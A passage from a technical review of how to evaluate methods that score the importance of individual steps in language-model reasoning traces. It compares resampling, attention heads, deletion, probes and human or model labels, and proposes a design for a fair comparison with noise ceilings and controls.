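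$$\text{attainability} = \frac{p_{\text{bare}} - p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{bare}} - p_{\text{full}}}$$

If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the shortened trace 4, attainability is 8/10 = 0.8, which just meets the threshold.

They compared three rankings. One came from gradients, which measure how much the probabilities of a later step's tokens would change if the vectors representing an earlier step changed slightly. Another came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the trace and ranked the steps. The third was random. The table shows the average size of the final subset (smaller is better) as a percentage of the steps left after the cut in stage 2.

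| Problems and ranking | GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek 14B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, gradients | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP, random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP, Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, gradients | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

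(HARP and MATH-500 are both sets of competition mathematics problems.)

The random ranking beat Gemini in all ten comparisons. It also beat the gradient method in one, OLMo 3 on HARP, although the paper describes that method as consistently best. In the other nine, the gradient method won by only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points. Most of the shortening evidently comes from the repeated trial and error in stage 4, which works fairly well in any order.

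The comparison with Gemini is slightly uneven because the random version skips stage 3 and tries removing every step. This takes much more computation, but it avoids a bad decision at the start. If Gemini discards a useful step as part of a batch, the search may have to keep several others to compensate. Gemini's poor result could therefore be due as much to those early decisions as to its ranking.

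Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a model's internals contain information about importance that its text does not reveal. This result is at best indirect evidence in the dispute over attention, because they use the gradient as their white-box signal and never read attention weights. The same procedure would test attention if stage 4 ranked the steps by receiver-head score.

Even a very short subset shows only that its steps are enough to reach the answer, not that the model used them in the original trace. Removing steps in a different order can also leave a different subset. Like other forced-answer tests, this one doesn't measure a step's influence on what the model writes next. For example, a plan can often be removed without changing the answer once the calculation it prompted is in the text.

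The filters in stages 1 and 2 also leave a selected group of problems. Only 15% to 47% remained, depending on the model and problem set, and the model answered all of these correctly. Pan and Pan's results on correctness filters suggest that other traces might behave differently.

### Probes and the labels they learn

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to distinguish steps that the gradient method discarded in stage 3 (removable) from steps that remained at the end (non-removable). The probes used activations from every layer, averaged over each step's tokens. With equal numbers of each kind, they classified about 80% to 84% of steps correctly. When the model processed a step without the prompt or the earlier reasoning, accuracy fell to between 57% and 76%.

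A step's activations can't depend on later text, so the probe makes its prediction before the model has written the steps that might use this one. The reported accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training and seem to have split the data by step rather than by problem, so steps from one trace could appear in both the training and test sets.

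Because the labels came from gradients, which depend on the activations that the probes read, the researchers retrained the probes on labels from the random ranking. Accuracy was still 75% to 83%, compared with 50% for labels assigned purely by chance. The probes are therefore detecting something about removability, not just a trace of the gradient method.

It is less clear whether the model represents which steps matter. The researchers also had one model read another's trace and trained a probe on the reading model's activations. This probe predicted the labels about as well as one trained on the activations of the model that wrote the trace. They interpret this as a sign that importance is a universal concept. But it also means that a good enough model can recover the labels by reading the text, so the probe's success needn't reveal anything particular to the computation that produced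 the trace.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, uses probes to predict resampling scores. A successful probe would provide these scores with little extra computation. The paper reports that probes reliably identify important sentences. It argues that the scores are therefore more likely to be real properties of the model's computation than artefacts of how researchers measure them.

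The argument rules out scores that are pure sampling noise, since no probe could predict those for new sentences, but it doesn't rule out systematic error, which is often easy to predict. If the similarity filter that Bogdan and colleagues use gave calculations scores that were too low, a probe could learn to recognise calculations, which can surely be identified from activations, and give them low scores too.

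Suppose a trace has 100 steps, of which 20 plans and 20 calculations matter, and the measurement labels every calculation as unimportant. A probe that reproduces these labels perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100%, but its true accuracy is 80%, and it misses half of the important steps. More training data would not help, because the extra labels would have the same fault.

A probe is better evidence if it is useful for more than predicting its labels. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise how far a model had got in forming its answer, using labels based on the answer's probability after each step. The probes also worked on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Using them to stop the reasoning early tested the model's behaviour as well, and accuracy hardly changed. This result supports the claim that the later steps weren't needed for the answer, but it can't be used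 to rank the steps before the stopping point.

### Rollouts as the reference

Rollouts let the model continue from text it wrote, so they avoid the gaps that deletion leaves. Du and colleagues used them to test how well language models judge which steps are important. They compared the models' judgments with self-advantage, the change that a step makes to the chance of ending at the trace's own answer. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that this change was larger than ten percentage points.

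The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and estimated that step's advantage. The researchers also fine-tuned the same four models as "critics" on rollout results from five sets of mathematics problems.

Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a judge could be 98% accurate by calling every step unimportant. The researchers therefore used the area under the precision–recall curve instead of accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. Random guessing scores about 0.02. Because the reference contains sampling error, even a perfect judge would score at most about 0.6 on average.

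The best judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on problems like those in the critics' training data, and about a sixth on a separate competition. Fine-tuning helped, but much more for responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Critics, on problems similar to the training data | Wrong final answer | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
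| Share of the top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Ceiling for that share | 61–62% | 72% |

In wrong responses, the critics' most confident choices were nearly as good as the reference allows. Du and colleagues caution that the critics may have done this partly by picking the step that announces the answer, which is often the consequential step in a wrong response. In correct responses, where one would most like to find the step that solved the problem, even trained critics found few clues in the text. With thinking mode on, consequential steps were even rarer, and the critics fell further short of the best result the reference allows.

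The reference is also imperfect. To reduce noise, the researchers looked for lasting changes in the model's chances. They detected 17,310 and kept the 7,563 that were large enough and that they could trace to exactly one step. In simulations, the procedure correctly located 96% of 30-point jumps but only about half of 15-point ones, so a judge that flags a genuine 15-point jump would get no credit about half the time. When the simulated chances climbed steadily over five steps, the procedure attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time, although such climbs seem to be uncommon in real traces.

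A more basic limit is that a step the model would have written anyway gets zero advantage, however many rollouts are run. A judge that marks such a step as important has failed to forecast the model's behaviour but may have understood the argument. A high attention score for the step also counts as a mistake against this reference, even if later sentences use what the step states. Resampling scores, however, come from almost the same procedure as the reference, so they should agree with it even where both are a poor guide to what this trace used.

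### People's judgements

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps influence later ones. The study gave 80 native English speakers with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions each, drawn from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 easy word problems. Each question marked a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in the target's place. Participants also saw how the replacement would begin.

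Participants were right 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody got more than 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who took longer over a question did no better on it. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy to 40%.

Levy and colleagues' conclusion that the story people find in a trace is not the process the model followed depends on their answer key. To build it, they removed one sentence before each target sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were. The key excludes the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply rewrite that sentence if it were removed. The key therefore omits every dependence on the previous sentence, which is probably the most common kind.

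In one of their examples, the problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option is the sentence where the model restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model still writes the target when this sentence is removed, since the prompt also gives the distance. The answer key marks "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" as correct, because without that remark the model goes on to say what it should find first instead of writing the target.

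Someone who chose the restatement would have found one source of the number, but the model could also have got the number elsewhere. The key instead identifies the sentence that affected what the model wrote next. The key may also exaggerate small effects, because the model always picked its most probable token. If the model gives "Each" a probability of 0.41 as the next word and "So" 0.40, a deletion that swaps these probabilities produces a different sentence, even though the model's predictions have barely changed.

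Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3-32B's. A score below chance suggests that people consistently favored options marked wrong in the answer key, perhaps because they were looking for where the information came from. The study is good evidence that people can't predict the effects of deletion by reading, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the reasoning. A fair test of that would need an answer key that also included redundant sources.

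### Labels from language models

Language models can label thousands of steps, and Nie and colleagues found their key-focus heads using labels on which three models agreed. Requiring agreement removes careless mistakes but not mistakes that all three models make. The models learned from similar text and probably share biases about what a tidy solution looks like. Dropping the disputed steps also removes the hard cases, so a head that correctly orders 95% of the remaining pairs might do much worse on pairs that include the dropped steps.

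The way the researchers divided the traces may also have made the labels easier to predict. They separated passages that open with "Wait" or "Let me double-check" from the text before them because such passages often contain redundant checking. A redundant step is therefore likely to open with a recognisable phrase. An attention head that gave these passages little attention could score well without tracking which steps the solution depends on.

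Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three labellers, was at most 60% accurate in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which gives a rough idea of how reliable such labels are. The labels for the key-focus heads could well be more accurate, because those tests used harder problems and shorter steps. But a plausible label evidently may not match what happens when the step is removed.

A person or model reading a trace can judge which steps the argument needs, but the model that wrote the trace may have reached its answer some other way. In Pan and Pan's example, a model worked out the correct value but gave the suggested one. Any careful reader would still label the working as essential to the solution. Plausible labels are therefore evidence about the text, and they are evidence about the model only when an intervention confirms them, as the removal test by Nie and colleagues partly did.

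The table sets out what each yardstick measures and which methods it tends to favour.

| Yardstick | What it measures | Which methods it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation curve | How quickly later text becomes improbable as the top-ranked steps are deleted | Deletion with log probabilities, above all AttriCoT |
| Shortest sufficient subset | How few steps the model needs to answer correctly at once | Methods that pick out the steps supplying results, over those that pick out plans |
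| Probe accuracy | How well activations predict an existing set of scores | Whichever method produced the scores |
| Rollouts | How far a step changes the chance of a given final answer | Resampling and advantage |
| Predicting single deletions, as in the study of human readers | Which sentence changes what the model writes next | Deletion from a fixed trace |
| Labels from people or language models | Which steps a reader thinks the solution needs | Judges that read the text, and attention heads that follow its visible structure |

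## How to design a fair comparison

Every criterion for judging methods on ordinary traces favours some method, so researchers should decide most of the comparison's design before they compute any scores. Otherwise they can, often unintentionally, pick the target, the number of attention heads or the set of traces after seeing which choice favours their preferred method.

### Fix the question first

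Both methods should estimate the same quantity, for the same unit of text and the same target. The published correlation of 0.22 between receiver-head scores and resampling scores concerns effects on later sentences, so it doesn't show whether the methods agree about which steps matter for the final answer. To test that, the resampling score should be computed from the distribution of answers, and the attention score should ideally measure attention from the text that states the answer.

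Both methods should score the same pieces of text, divided by the same rule. The choice of unit matters because two methods can pick neighbouring sentences that belong to the same thought, as with sentences 12 and 13 of the base-16 trace. Researchers also have to choose whether the target is the correct answer or the one the trace reached. Finally, they have to decide whether to leave out the sentences after the model has settled on an answer, as Bogdan and colleagues did.

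Publishing these decisions beforehand lets readers check them. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) fixed the sampling settings and decision rule before the main experiments, labelled the analyses added later, and disclosed that no outside party had time-stamped the plan.

### Predict where the methods should differ

Two methods can disagree while both are right, so the plan should list the sentences on which the researchers expect disagreement and explain why they expect it. For example, a sentence stating a result that the model would nearly always restate should get high attention and low counterfactual importance.

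Predictions are more useful if they include the size of the effect. Researchers can estimate this from the restatement rate in a pilot run, as in the tank example. The plan should also name a result that would count against each method, because after the fact one can explain almost any disagreement by saying that the methods measure different things.

### Choose a neutral yardstick

Perturbation curves favour the deletion method of Wei and colleagues, while rollouts favour resampling. To compare resampling with receiver heads, researchers can use a test that neither score uses, which is to change a value or decision everywhere it appears and check whether the answer changes accordingly. This test is still closer to resampling because it edits text and lets the model continue. Researchers should therefore also make the change in the model's internal activations and report both results.

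This works only for sentences with a checkable alternative. For ordinary traces, Nie and colleagues' removal test is a reasonable substitute, because neither resampling nor receiver heads depends on deletion.

### Rankings that ignore the content

A ranking can score well without using the content of any sentence. In the similar task of finding the step where an AI agent's run went wrong, always guessing the last step scores well if the labelled step is usually the last one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore compares each method with random guessing and with rules that always choose the first, middle or last step. It picks the best positional rule on a random half of the runs and scores it on the other half, averaging over many splits, so that the rule's score isn't inflated by choosing and testing it on the same runs.

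For reasoning traces, the equivalent controls rank sentences from first to last, from last to first, by length in tokens, or at random. Nikankin and colleagues included a random ranking as a control, and it was hard to beat.

Position can also create agreement between two methods. If $\rho_{xy}$ is the correlation between their scores, and $\rho_{xz}$ and $\rho_{yz}$ are each method's correlation with position, then the correlation that remains after allowing for position is

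$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

If both methods' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with sentence position, a correlation of 0.22 between them would fall to 0.07 after controlling for position. This partial correlation only removes the effect of a steady rise or fall along the trace. Comparing sentences within the same fifth of the trace would also handle scores that peak in the middle.

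Researchers should repeat the comparison within each sentence type too, because agreement about types alone could produce a correlation close to the published one.

### Choosing the heads

A fair test compares receiver heads with randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Bogdan and colleagues used this control when they disabled heads, but not when they correlated attention with resampling. A researcher could draw a thousand random sets of 64 heads, matching the number of receiver heads in each layer, and compute the correlation for each set. If most sets also reach the receiver heads' correlation of about 0.22, choosing heads by kurtosis does not improve the correlation.

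Researchers should fix the number of heads in advance. Bogdan and colleagues used the top 16, 32 and 64 in different analyses. Reporting the best of three independent versions of a score would inflate it by about 0.85 standard errors on average, but the bias here would be smaller because the sets of 16, 32 and 64 heads overlap. Based on the published confidence interval, the standard error of the 0.22 is roughly 0.03, so choosing the best head count can't explain much of it. But three head counts, three minimum distances and two ways of averaging make 18 versions, and picking the best of 18 independent versions would add about 1.8 standard errors on average.

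Researchers can tune the number of heads on a separate set of problems. Tuning would also help them avoid averaging over too many heads. Nie and colleagues found that only a few heads separated essential steps from redundant ones, so an average over 64 heads could hide the useful ones.

### The shuffled-text baseline

A model may attend to its reasoning because of the text's position, regardless of its content. To test for this, Basu and Chakraborty measure the attention from the final-answer token to the reasoning at each layer, first with the original chain of thought and then with its sentences shuffled. They report an "attention drop" for each version, without saying exactly how they calculate it, and take the gap between the two as a sign that the model responds to content.

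On film reviews, the drop for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 26% with the real text and 7% with the shuffled text, a gap of 19 percentage points. The table shows the gaps over five tasks, with 50 examples each.

| Model | Gap between real and shuffled text, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7B | 7 to 19 on four tasks, 3 on medical questions |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 to 15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 to 6 |

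Basu and Chakraborty call gaps of at least 7 points "semantic" and smaller ones "positional". They chose this cut-off from a break in their own results, between gaps of 6 and 7 points, so the labels mean little for gaps close to it. The broad difference between the smallest model and the other two is more convincing. Shuffling also moves the sentence that states the answer away from the end, which alone could change the attention pattern.

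The smallest model had a gap of zero on school mathematics, yet the paper reports that removing a step changed its answer 55% of the time. That figure may not describe this model, because it is also the paper's average for its small models on that task. If it does, the model depends on text in a way that this attention measure does not detect.

The published test covers the reasoning as a whole. To adapt it to single sentences, a researcher could shuffle the sentences in a trace many times and record the average receiver-head score at each position. Subtracting that average from a sentence's score in the real trace would leave the part of the score that position doesn't explain. Shuffled reasoning is unusual text for a model, though, so this method controls for position but doesn't measure importance.

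### The noise ceiling

A low correlation between two methods may simply mean that one of them is noisy. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that would repeat if someone measured it again. If a reference has signal variance $\sigma_s^2$ and each of its $n$ repeated measurements has noise variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, the average of the measurements has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}$$

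Even a perfect method could reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{R}$ with this reference, a limit called the noise ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz et al., 2026) examines how researchers estimate this ceiling for brain recordings. It cites earlier work showing that people often forget the square root and treat the reliability $R$ as the highest possible correlation.

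The same approach works for resampling:

1. Split the 100 rollouts for each condition into two random halves.
2. Compute every sentence's importance from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores.
3. Convert that correlation, $r$, to the reliability of all 100 rollouts with the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$.
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

If the halves correlate at 0.33, the full set has a reliability of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.71. These figures are only approximate for KL divergence, because its upward bias also depends on the number of rollouts.

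When both scores are noisy, the correlation they would have without noise is roughly

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_x R_y}}$$

Suppose resampling has a reliability of 0.50 and the receiver-head score has a reliability of 0.67. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.22 for unreliability then gives 0.22 / √(0.50 × 0.67), or about 0.38.

Both reliabilities are assumptions. Bogdan and colleagues do report a figure of 0.67, but it describes how consistent the heads' kurtosis is across problems, not how repeatable the sentence scores are. Attention scores may in fact be far more reliable than this. The top 16 heads correlated with each other at 0.60 on average, and if they count as 16 repeated measurements, the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 0.96. The correction depends heavily on such choices:

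| Assumed reliability of resampling | Assumed reliability of attention | 0.22 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

High reliability doesn't make a score accurate. Heads that share a bias towards certain positions produce similar scores, and the correction can't remove that bias.

Underestimating the reliability makes the corrected figure too high. Maier and colleagues found that the usual estimators underestimate the ceiling in some settings. The correction can be modest. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares image models with brain recordings from 61 people. The two halves of the brain data correlated at 0.578, which gives a reliability of 0.732 for the whole group. Correcting for noise in the recordings raised one model's correlation from 0.390 to 0.456.

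The correction is also only approximate for rank correlations, because Charles Spearman derived it in 1904 for ordinary ones. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, handle this by correcting the ordinary correlation and converting the result, on the assumption that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution:

$$\rho_{\text{rank}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{ordinary}}}{2}\right)$$

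For methods that estimate how training data affect a model, assuming a normal distribution predicted the rank correlation to within 0.006 on average in each of 220 settings. In the example above, the conversion still gives 0.38. But most importance scores are near zero and a few are large, so their distribution is far from normal, and researchers should also report the uncorrected figure.

Vary and colleagues also examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between repeating each measurement, which reduces noise, and measuring more things. They estimated the noise from two repeats and corrected for it, matching the accuracy of a standard five-repeat evaluation with two to five times less retraining. A similar study of reasoning traces could use fewer rollouts per sentence and more problems if it only needs the overall correlation, but identifying individual steps takes more rollouts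 per sentence.

### Testing hundreds of steps

Suppose a trace has 300 steps, none of which changes the answer. If a researcher tests each step at the usual 5% level, about 15 will seem to have an effect. Neighbouring tests also share rollouts, so one lucky batch can produce a false rise followed by a false fall.

Du and colleagues avoid this with changepoint detection. They estimate the chance of the trace's own answer after every step, using 50 rollouts each, and treat the series as flat stretches separated by jumps. If a stretch contains $N$ rollouts in total, of which $K$ reach that answer, its cost is

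$$C = -\big[K\log\hat{p} + (N-K)\log(1-\hat{p})\big], \qquad \hat{p} = K/N$$

The PELT algorithm divides the trace to minimize the total cost, including a fixed penalty for each jump. The penalty was 6 for most of their data. Suppose the chance is 50% for 25 steps and 60% for the next 25. Dividing the series there lowers the cost by about 12.6, more than the penalty, so the algorithm marks a jump. With only one step on each side, the cost would fall by just 0.5. Reliably detecting a 10-point change between two single steps would take about 392 rollouts per step, but 25 steps together have 1,250.

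Du and colleagues set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces contained a false jump. The full procedure, which also checks the size and position of each jump, wrongly labelled a step in fewer than 4 in 10,000 flat traces. Testing each step separately produced such errors in 14% to 25% of flat traces, even though that test also looked for changes of more than ten points. A standard correction for multiple tests nearly eliminated these errors, but the corrected test found at most 5% of real 20-point jumps, compared with 73% to 77% for the changepoint method.

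The difference also appeared in real traces. Du and colleagues selected steps using half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half. The check confirmed 97% to 99% of the changepoint steps and 10% to 36% of the steps tested one by one.

Evaluators can treat these steps as clear positives and measure how highly each method ranks them. The remaining steps are undetermined, because the procedure misses many small jumps and ignores changes that last only one step. Like any reference built from rollouts, this list can't be the only standard for judging the methods.

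### When identical requests disagree

A model can produce different text when sent the same request twice, even with the same random seed. The software processes requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the other requests in the batch. The resulting small differences in rounding can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally probable.

Matteson measured the consequences on school mathematics problems. At tokens where the model's top two choices were close, Matteson continued the text from each choice and compared how often the answers were right. Excluding estimates that were always zero, 9% to 23% of the estimates differed between two identical batches in whether they were positive, negative or zero. The figure was still 13.8% when the model always chose the most probable token in its continuations. Feeding the earlier text back in as a new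 prompt, as resampling studies usually do, increased the rate of such differences by a further 14 to 28 percentage points.

Most of these disagreements were between zero and a non-zero effect, and each estimate used at most 16 continuations per choice. Matteson found no sign that the errors favoured one direction, so averages over many steps are fairly reliable. Lists of the most important steps are less reliable. Of the tokens that showed a large effect in at least one of two identical runs, only 63% to 96% showed it in both, depending on the model and settings.

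Seeds don't fully determine the text, so reusing them won't make a two-point difference trustworthy. With 100 fresh rollouts on each side, ordinary sampling error includes this randomness. Researchers can repeat part of the study exactly and report how often the results differ, as Matteson recommends. They can also use software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch, which made the estimates identical at all 395 positions tested.

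### Analysing the results

Researchers should compute the agreement between the two methods separately for each trace and then average the results. Pooling sentences from all the traces would let long traces dominate, and differences between whole traces could look like agreement about which sentences matter.

Researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, keeping all the traces of each problem together. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly resamples prompts, keeping together the two attention heads it measures on each. Treating the roughly 2,900 sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' study as independent would give an interval of about ±0.04 around the correlation. Their published interval, based on traces, is nearly twice as wide. Resampling their ten problems might widen it further, but ten is too few for a reliable interval.

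A fair comparison should report the overlap among top-ranked sentences as well as the correlation. Comparing two halves of the resampling data gives the upper limit for this overlap. For example, if the halves share only seven of their top 14 sentences in a 144-sentence trace, an attention score that shares five of its top 14 with resampling performs well.

The sample should include wrong answers, because keeping only correct ones can change the result and because the important steps differ between correct and wrong answers. In a small Qwen model with thinking mode off, Du and colleagues found that the steps most likely to shift the outcome were those expressing doubt or checking work in correct responses, and the step announcing the answer in wrong responses. A method that just ranks answer announcements highly would look good on wrong answers and poor on correct ones, so the two groups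 need separate results.

More than one model family is necessary too, since the receiver-head results already differ between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models.

### An example study

Suppose a team wants to know whether counterfactual importance and receiver-head scores find the sentences that determine the answer. It writes a program that generates problems about the total price of a shop order. The model must state certain choices as it works, including some that affect the total, such as whether to subtract a discount before or after adding delivery, and some that don't, such as whether to work in pounds or pence. It must also calculate some results used to find the total, such as the delivery charge, and some that aren't, such as the number of items.

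The team uses 40 problems and two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. It picks problems on which each model makes each choice at least 25% of the time and is right 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem and model, it takes one correct and one incorrect trace, 160 in all, and scores two sentences of each kind per trace. The program varies the order of the tasks so that position doesn't reveal which sentences matter.

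Before scoring anything, the team writes down its predictions:

| Sentence | Counterfactual importance | Receiver-head score |
|---|---|---|
| Choice that changes the total | High | High |
| Choice that doesn't | Low | Low |
| Result that the total needs | Low, because the model would write it again | High |
| Result that the total doesn't need | Low | Low |

To judge the methods, the team tests which sentences the model uses. It reverses each choice or changes each result everywhere it appears, first in the text and then in the model's activations, and checks whether the answer changes as it should according to the program. A sentence counts as used if the answer changes this way in most continuations in both tests.

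| Work | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Resampling: 1,280 sentences, 100 rollouts with each and 100 without | 256,000 |
| Swaps: 20 continuations in the text and 20 in the activations | 51,200 |
| Exact repeat of a tenth of the resampling | 25,600 |
| Total | 332,800 |

By comparison, resampling the 20 traces of Bogdan and colleagues took about 288,000 rollouts.

For each method, the team counts how often a used sentence scores higher than an unused one of the same kind in the same trace. If every swap works, there are 320 pairs of choices and 320 pairs of results. Guessing would get 50% right, with a 95% interval of about 7 points either side if pairs from the same problem are only slightly alike. A method passes if its whole interval is above 65% and fails if its whole interval is below 65%. A method whose scores have a rank correlation of 0.22 with the truth would order about 57% of pairs correctly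 and would be very unlikely to pass.

The comparison applies both tests to receiver heads, using the top 64 heads identified on ten other problems. Receiver heads also fail if they do no better than random heads from the same layers. If they pass the test on results but fail the one on choices, they help find information that later text reuses, but not decisions.

The team tests resampling only on choices, since it predicted that resampling would give needed results low scores. Resampling could still fail this test, because the similarity filter may treat a change of rule as a restatement and discard the rollouts that show its effect. For example, "I'll subtract the discount before delivery" and "I'll subtract the discount after delivery" differ by only one word. If an interval includes 65%, the team can't decide either way and needs more problems.
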